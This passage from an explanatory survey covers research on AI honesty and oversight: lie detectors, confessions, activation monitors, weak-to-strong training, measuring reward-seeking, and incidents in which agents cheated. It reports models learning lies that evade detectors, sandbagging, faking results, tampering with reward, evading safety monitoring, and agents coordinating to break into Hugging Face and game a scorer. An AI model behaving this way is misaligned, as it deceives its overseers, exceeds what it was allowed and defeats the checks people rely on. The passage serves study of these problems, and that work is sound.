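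People can label the first two cases correctly, but both reporters also answer them correctly. If the third case is in the training data, people will label it "yes", and training will favour the wrong reporter. More labels of the same kind don't help. As in Lang and colleagues' account of RLHF, training a reporter on the answers of someone with a limited view can teach it that view, even if it has access to the AI's internal activity.

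A developer who favours the simpler reporter may not get the truthful one. An advanced AI may represent the world in concepts unlike ours, and translating them could be more complicated than predicting what a person would say. The 2021 report considered many training strategies and described how each might fail. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still names eliciting latent knowledge as an example of alignment research that is hard to supervise, unlike work on failures that public benchmarks can measure.

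### Adding a lie detector to preference labels

For simpler cases, researchers can build a rough version of the reporter, called a lie detector. It estimates whether a response is deceptive from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The best detectors are very accurate on examples similar to their training data. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when the detector also influences the model's training.

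The dataset contains about 65,000 examples created with AI models. Each has background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks the company's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer says there was no incident.

Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of the examples, for which they supplied the correct labels. Simulated labellers then chose between the two answers in the remaining examples. They tended to prefer a lie, unless the detector flagged it. An undetected lie had a value of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, then

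average value of a lie = 2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is lower than the value of the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. A policy that lied indiscriminately would therefore do worse than an honest one even with a mediocre detector. But a policy can learn to produce mostly the lies that the detector misses. Three of the trained policies gave these results on 100 prompts:

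| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Responses that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

When the detector caught 57% of lies, the average lie was worth only 0.29, but the second policy still lied almost all the time. Policies trained with GRPO generally became overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies.

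Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on recorded pairs of answers, without having it try out answers of its own. It kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. The policy learned how often the labellers preferred lies, but apparently not which lies would escape detection. However, DPO usually gives somewhat weaker results than methods that let the policy explore.

The penalty for drifting from a reference model also affected how often the model lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of responses. The penalty had less effect when the detector caught about 90% of lies. The penalty promoted honesty because the reference model was already fairly honest, and with a deceptive reference model it would presumably have promoted deception.

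Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, along with limited exploration and a strong penalty for drift. They also recommend keeping a second monitor out of the labelling to check whether the policy has adapted to the first. Qwen's trajectory monitor would need the same kind of check.

These thresholds come from one dataset, simulated labellers and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Every lie in the dataset contradicts a fact in the prompt, and a lie of that kind is much easier to define than a misleading account of a long project. The effect of using larger models is also unclear. Lie detectors tend to improve with scale, but a larger reward model may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. In the experiments, a more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. Developers of reasoning models have also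 been reducing or dropping the drift penalty, so one of the three safeguards may not be practical for them.

### Confessions with a reward of their own

A developer can also ask the model what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't lower that reward.

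This separation avoids the conflict in the plagiarism example, where a reward large enough to make copiers confess also made open copying the best choice. Suppose an essay earns 0.9 whether it is original or copied, and the confession earns 1 if it names the source of copied text or 0.7 if it claims originality without proof. A model that has copied earns 0.3 more by naming its source, but this doesn't reinforce the copying, because training credits the extra reward only to the confession.

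Copying still earns as much reward as original work, so the method doesn't discourage it. OpenAI writes of confessions, "They do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." A developer who reads the confessions can repair the faulty check or discard the affected outputs. But if the developer deducts reward from answers whose confessions admit to cheating, the model can again earn more by hiding it.

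The confession judge can also make mistakes, so the model might learn to fool it as well. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. It gives the example of a programming problem that the model has a 10% chance of solving properly and a 50% chance of passing by a trick, which makes the trick the better choice for the main answer. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, an honest confession is still the better choice as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. This should be easy to achieve, because a model that used a trick can show exactly what it did.

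In one experiment that supports this argument, a model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words. The same AI judge, which was bad at counting, scored both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to print false word counts after its sentences, and the judge missed more and more of its failures. But the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Checking one sentence that a confession points out is easier than checking a whole text. The result is weaker evidence about faults that are hard to demonstrate even when someone points them out.

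In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, not only those with bad behaviour. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 11% of those. According to OpenAI, almost all of these failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions therefore do little to reveal mistakes the model doesn't recognize, which were also a problem for AI critics.

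Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the model seldom accused itself falsely even before training. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to link the behaviour to a specific instruction it had broken. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which a model may deliberately underperform because it has read that a high score would prevent its deployment. In most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why, a significant omission because the reason distinguishes deliberate underperformance from a mistake.

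Judging a confession doesn't require knowing the right answer, so developers could add confessions to all of their reinforcement learning, not just to special honesty tests. The model that confesses also did the work, so it can draw on internal activity that never appeared in its written reasoning. But a fixed form limits what it reports. Barak and colleagues note that a model might honestly answer the questions people ask and still not reveal something nobody thought to ask about. In their early comparisons, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning often did better than one that read confessions, though many of those tests concerned hints and biases rather than misconduct.

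### Reading the model's internal activity

Written reasoning may become less useful as a check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, has shifted from trying to explain them fully to working on safety tools it can use within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

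One of Anthropic's tools turns a language model's internal activations into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy writes a description of a set of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies more when the reconstruction is closer to the original, so the description has to carry information about what was happening inside the model.

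In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers supported this finding with other methods, which was necessary because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even understandable. In principle, the two copies could converge on wording that helps with the reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Unlike the problem with the diamond, this one involves no human labels, but it also leaves people without a simple way to confirm that a description means what it appears to mean.

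*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it efficiently enough for large-scale monitoring. Such a probe could catch a memorized fix that leaves no trace in the agent's commands, if the model represents using it as cheating. It would be less likely to catch a policy like the robot hand's, which may not have represented a camera or a judge at all.

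Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey, the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. For now, a developer has more reason to use an internal reading to decide which outputs people should investigate than to treat it as proof that an output is honest. Using it as a reward would be riskier still, because the policy would then be trained against the detector, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

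## Training where checking works and relying on transfer

A developer who can't reliably check some kind of task can leave it out of training. The developer then trains the model only on tasks with good checks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and hopes that what it learns will also make it better at the tasks left out. This prevents training from directly reinforcing tricks that would fool a weak check on those tasks, although bad habits learned on the checked tasks may carry over too.

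Researchers test whether an ability transfers by using tasks whose answers they know but withhold from training, as in sandwiching experiments.

### From easy problems to hard ones

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested how well language models answer hard questions after training on easy ones. Some comparisons used third-grade questions for training and college-level questions for testing. The paper also measured how well the models answered the hard questions with no labelled training data and after training on hard questions. Training on easy questions often produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard ones did. For example, if a model scored 50% with no labelled data and 70% after training on hard questions, a result in that range would mean a score of 64% to 70% after training on easy ones.

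Hard questions can also cost more to label, and their labels can contain more mistakes, so a developer may do better on hard questions by collecting easy ones for training. But the benefit may shrink once the difference in difficulty is large enough, and the models may have memorized some of the hard answers before the experiment. People could answer every test question, so the results may not hold for unsolved scientific questions, which nobody can label.

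*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) starts from the observation that models that imitate solutions to easy problems often fail on hard ones. The researchers instead transferred an evaluator from easy problems to hard ones. They trained it on competition mathematics problems from the three easiest of five levels, then used it to score attempts at harder problems, either to pick the best attempt or as a reward for reinforcement learning. With human supervision on only the easy levels, this could outperform both imitation and final-answer reinforcement learning with supervision on all five levels.

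Judging may transfer better because a step such as dividing both sides of an equation follows the same rules in easy and hard problems. But the evaluator is a learned reward model used outside the range of its training data. A policy trained against it for long enough could learn to exploit its mistakes, as policies did with the reward models in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

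Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a different situation, in which the supervisor labels the hard tasks but often gets them wrong. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor, and a larger one was the student. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure that later studies adopted. Researchers first train the small model on correct labels. The small model then labels new examples, and the large model trains on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, the researchers train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The measure of success is

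performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student scores 72%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60% of the gap. A student that reproduced all of its supervisor's answers would score 60%, the same as the supervisor, and recover none of the gap.

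A student can therefore improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student solving problems with numerical answers outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. For problems with a fixed set of answers, the paper finds that the student's success depends on an accurate supervisor whose confidence matches how often it is right. The student also shouldn't train on the supervisor's labels for too long, because it starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

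A student model can disagree with its supervisor more easily when the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern. If a small model mislabels film reviews at random, a student that can already tell praise from complaint has little to learn from the mistakes, but if the small model always takes sarcasm for praise, the student can learn that rule instead. Burns and colleagues examined how much students imitate such mistakes. They also tried adding a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, so that it can more easily depart from a label. This improved accuracy on most of their language tasks, though it would presumably also entrench any mistakes the student was already confident about.

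The gap recovered doesn't show which mistakes remain. Two students can both score 72%, one with scattered errors and the other with errors on every sarcastic review. The second would be a much worse reward model, because a policy could learn to exploit its errors on sarcasm.

The method has worked poorly when the supervisor is far behind the student. In image recognition experiments, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used several versions of an old neural network, AlexNet, as supervisors for a student with a ceiling of 74% accuracy. When the supervisor's accuracy was close to that ceiling, the student recovered much of the gap between the two, but the share it recovered fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. This is discouraging because the research is meant to prepare for AI systems far more capable than the people supervising them.

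### Labels chosen because they fit together

*Unsupervised elicitation* does without a supervisor's labels. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), called internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can predict from one another. Suppose the task is to decide which solutions to some mathematics problems are correct. The version for large datasets works as follows:

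1. A pretrained model guesses a label for every solution.
2. The algorithm removes contradictions. Two solutions that give 12 and 15 as the answer to the same problem can't both be correct, so it keeps the most probable combination of labels that avoids this.
3. It divides the solutions into groups, trains a copy of the model on all the groups but one, and has that copy relabel the remaining group. It does this for each group in turn and removes any new contradictions.
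4. It trains the model on the new labels and returns to step 3.

On tests of mathematics, truthfulness and chat preferences, models trained this way did about as well as models trained on correct labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation based on coherence, the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a set of answers taken together. Choosing the most coherent set is equivalent to choosing the one with the shortest description when descriptions are encoded using the model's probabilities. The paper proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when those probabilities are a good approximation of the process that produced the data.

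The method can't find a standard that the model has no basis to predict. If someone simply likes poems that mention the sun, a model could consistently label a collection of poems by literary quality instead, and only labels from that person, not the poems themselves, could show that this was the wrong standard.

Widely shared errors cause a related problem. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, one reporter told the truth and the other reported what people would believe. Both gave consistent answers, and a model trained on human writing might find the second reporter's answers easier to predict. So success on questions with known answers doesn't show that the most coherent labels will be true where people are mistaken.

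### AI agents that looked for better methods

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents work on the problem. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including training on the supervisor's labels and a form of unsupervised elicitation. The best of these methods recovered 23% of the gap in predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97%. Their work cost about $18,000.

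One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, combines the supervisor's label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the supervisor prefers response A and is right 70% of the time, while the student thinks there is an 80% chance that B is better. By Bayes' rule,

chance that B is better = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

The student therefore trains on a label that leans towards B. If the student had put the chance that B was better at only 55%, the result would have been 34%, and the label would have leaned towards A, the supervisor's choice. The full method estimates the supervisor's reliability separately for different kinds of examples and updates the estimates as the student improves.

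Something like this seems to have happened when the researchers applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The model's own preferences were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers suspect that drawing them out better would have helped.

The 97% is also probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to find the correct label. Others trained models with many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. But the best method also worked on mathematics and programming data that the agents hadn't used to develop it, so these tricks don't fully explain its success. A second method also worked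 on mathematics but failed on programming, where the student's initial predictions were much weaker.

The search depended on a reliable check, because every score came from correct labels. A developer couldn't run the same search on a task that nobody can label, and would have to hope that a method found on labeled tasks would work there too.

### Research papers and freelance projects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study that Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote. The study gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments.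 The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money for the model unspent. Their AI reviewers never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. At least in these two projects, the agents had useful criticism but lacked the judgement to act on it.

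This is evidence of a gap, but showing that the gap is growing would require repeated measurements of both kinds of task. The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but both models are older than the best ones now available. Kirgis and colleagues also didn't compare models with different training, so the result doesn't show how much training on checkable tasks contributes to any model's research ability.

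The Remote Labor Index provides a contrasting observation. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced it to measure how much remote work AI can automate. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals an average of about 29 hours each. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people compare each AI-made result with one from a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives the best score at launch and three from July 2026:

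| Date | AI system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

No program can decide whether a client would accept an animation, so the rise is strong evidence that progress isn't confined to work that programs can check. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because the models may have been trained directly on similar work. Developers already use rubrics and AI judges to reward models for making web pages and doing office tasks. Some of the increase comes from better tools around the models. In the July tests, a second AI agent criticized each result like a demanding client and the first agent then revised it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Claude Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, while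 the other models had $50.

Researchers could measure transfer by training a copy of a model only on tasks with automatic checks and having people judge its freelance work before and after this training. Training directly on freelance projects would need a better judge than current AI models. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges tuned on older models, the judges overestimated Opus 4.8's score by a factor of about 2.5, so people had rejected at least 60% of the projects the judges approved. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

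The rise in the index is consistent with the rejection of the research papers, because some work is hard to check automatically but still not open-ended. A freelance client says what to deliver and supplies the files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe the index's tasks as well defined and fairly self-contained, and conclude that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs. The agents that wrote the research papers, however, had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer the question and when the answer was good enough.

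Epoch AI, a research organization, found a similar difference when it tested models on its own employees' tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average and did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that these two models also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

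## What a passed check shows about the trained model

Tests such as Epoch AI's measure how well a model does new work, but not what it has learned to aim for. It may have learned to do what people ask, or to satisfy whatever scores its work. Both kinds of model can pass the same checks, but they may behave very differently when a check is weak or missing.

### Why the difference stays hidden

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of correct behaviour with a wrong cause. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right, which earned full reward as long as the coin stayed there.

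Developers can correct this agent by moving the coin during training, because running to the right then stops earning reward. Varying the tasks in this way may not correct a language model that has learned to predict its grader (researchers' term for the checker). If the grader rewards collecting the coin, such a model collects the coin wherever it is. More varied tasks don't lower its reward as long as it predicts the grader correctly, and when it predicts wrongly, training only improves its predictions.

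| What users want | What the grader rewards | A model that follows users | A model that follows the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | Working code | Writes working code | Writes working code |
| Working code | Passing three known tests | Writes working code | Stores the three answers if that is easier |
| Working code | Nothing, because nobody is grading | Writes working code | Hard to predict |

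When users and the grader agree, training can't separate the two models. When they disagree, training favours the model that follows the grader.

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, since a model that skips difficult tests out of habit is hacking even if it has no notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model may also do honest work whenever it expects the grader to reward honest work.

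A model could please its grader as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from modifying it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current reward-seeking is mostly the first kind. The distinction matters most when the grader loses its influence, because a model that pleased the grader only as a means then has no reason to continue.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

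Some models write openly about their graders while reasoning, but reading that reasoning doesn't reveal every action aimed at the grader. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. At least some of those actions therefore came without any written reasoning about the grader.

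Researchers could also state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but capable models can recognize this as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on GPT-5.5, the model identified the conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and submitted code in the user's preferred style.

A method that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in July 2026 changes a model's beliefs through training. An AI model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, in which an invented fact is true. In one version of the documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other version reverses these preferences. The researchers train one copy of a model on each version and give both copies the same programming tasks.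 The documents never describe AI models acting on these preferences, so the copies can't simply imitate behavior described in the documents.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the result as

grader gap = share of outputs with comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

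If the copies use comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their programs, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. A model that used comprehensions 80% of the time out of habit would do so in both copies, so its gap would be zero. A model that followed users instead of the grader would have a negative gap.

The documents need to say that users have the opposite preference, because a helpful model told only about the grader's taste might reasonably infer that users share it. Something similar happened in an early trial, in which the researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents about an invented EU law favouring comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and switched to comprehensions.

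Percentage points understate changes near 0% or 100%, so the full paper mostly compares odds. Going from 30% to 80% multiplies the odds by about 9, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11, although the gap is only 9 points.

### A grader gap that grew during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run for o3 that included no safety training. They averaged the results over 14 programming evaluations and three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader gap generally rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against the EU law. So the model was becoming more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to every preference it had read about.

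Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
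|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A developer who tested only models that expected the grader to reward honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training had made the models more honest. The other column shows how much of that honesty depended on the expected reward. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

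The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. The comparison between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The results also don't describe the released o3, which had safety training. Such training might reduce the gap, or it might mainly teach a model what graders reward in safety tests. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for the second possibility from an earlier study, in which alignment training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

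### Does the measurement work?

Researchers needed models whose aims they already knew, so they trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each copy favored the party it was trained to please.

They then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained to hack their rewards. The hacking version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the hacking less deeply.

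The rise from 33 to 86 points can support the conclusions that the method detects reward-seeking and that training a model to hack increases reward-seeking, but it can't establish both by itself. The three models trained to please known parties provide separate support for the method, which makes the conclusion about hacking more believable.

The gap might also arise because the documents about the grader are more convincing than those about users. The researchers matched the documents in length and tone but couldn't rule this out. However, the gap grew during o3's training, and a fixed difference in the documents would more easily explain a constant gap. Models also didn't always recall the planted facts during the tasks, and the method measures reward-seeking only in the kind of task the researchers chose.

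Evidence from inside other models supports this. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack, and weakening or shifting its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. A model can be aware of a grader without obeying it, but it has to be aware of the grader before it can learn to obey it.

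### From hacking tests to wider misbehaviour

If training teaches a model to put the grader first, the habit might spread beyond programming tests. Højmark and colleagues cite several studies in which it did, including one from 2025 led by Monte MacDiarmid of Anthropic. Models trained on overt reward hacking behaved worse on prompts unlike those in their training.

In August 2026, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers tested this on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew to be hackable. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to hack them. In later simulations it also carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward, gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Its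 written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misconduct that would earn a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. They found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural evaluations that the model was misaligned. A model like this has no reason to misbehave in an evaluation that doesn't reward misconduct, so passing one is weak evidence about how it will act when cheating is rewarded.

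Qi and colleagues consider this training setup a plausible stand-in for a run in which the developer made no significant effort to prevent or detect hacking. Real runs include such efforts, and a developer wouldn't deliberately select environments because they were hackable. A few flawed environments among many sound ones might have a much weaker effect. Comparing the trained model with the starting model also can't separate the effect of hacking from the effect of further reinforcement learning. That would require training a copy of the starting model for just as long on repaired versions of the same environments.

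The later misconduct also happened in simulations, and a model might behave differently if it thought its targets were real. However, in one simulation Hacker-Opus attacked a target after describing it as real, which weakens that objection.

### Permitting the trick during training

Qi and colleagues expect some hacking to get through in very large training runs, and expect prevention to become harder as models improve. They recommend attacking the environments in advance to find flaws, monitoring the training records, and adding methods that limit the harm from hacks developers miss. One such method is inoculation prompting, in which developers change the instructions during training to permit the hack.

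Suppose a model keeps writing programs that store the answers to three tests instead of calculating medians. The developers could add a line to the prompt saying that any program that passes the tests is acceptable. Storing the answers earns the same reward as before, but it no longer violates the request. Training is then less likely to teach the model that the grader's verdict matters more than the user's request. After training, the developers remove the line and hope that the model still follows the request, which now calls for a program that actually calculates medians.

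According to Højmark and colleagues, inoculation prompting can partly prevent the spread to wider misbehaviour, though models trained this way can still generalize badly. The example suggests one reason. The added line removes a case where following the grader earned more reward than following the user, but it doesn't create any case where following the user earns more, so a model that already follows the grader loses no reward. The method also leaves the faulty check in place, so the model still gets no practice at the real task when it writes programs that store answers.

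Hacking can also spread between models without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see one another's submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to see. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

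Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. The effect also carried over to a different problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

Some agents may have taken the statement about visible tests as permission, much as developers intend when they use inoculation prompting, so the 33% could overstate the agents' willingness to break rules. This affects the comparison between 70% and 32% less. That comparison also gives developers a reason to remove detected cheats from any record that other agents can read, in addition to denying reward for them.

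### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days working together to make the scorer accept results obtained by cheating.

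noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, and that METR concluded their main motive was to understand how the scorer worked. If they had only wanted answers, they could have stopped after the first few hours. They apparently expected the scorer to reject correct answers obtained by forbidden methods, as the published version of the test does. Checking how an agent reached its answer is generally a good idea, but these agents responded by directing their efforts at the check.

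This is about as clear a case of reward-seeking as anyone has observed outside an experiment, since the agents' beliefs about scoring shaped their actions for days. It doesn't show how they would have behaved without scoring. The test may also have contributed to the behavior. The investigators estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs couldn't be exploited in the intended way, which left many agents with no honest way to succeed. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

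The investigators had to infer the agents' motives from messages and written reasoning, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models to read the records. They also couldn't run experiments on the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Qi and colleagues investigated possible causes by simulating this incident and others. Hacker-Opus took part in all of the simulated attacks. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the real attacks, but their experiment can't show what happened in OpenAI's training. Anthropic has reported a similar problem. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit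 of a narrow task" and motivated reasoning as the two alignment problems behind the incidents.

### How often current models cheat

Most published figures on safety come from the companies that make the models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security firm launched in December 2026, offers an outside measurement of 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the reward-hacking test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's own page with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the results:

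| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |
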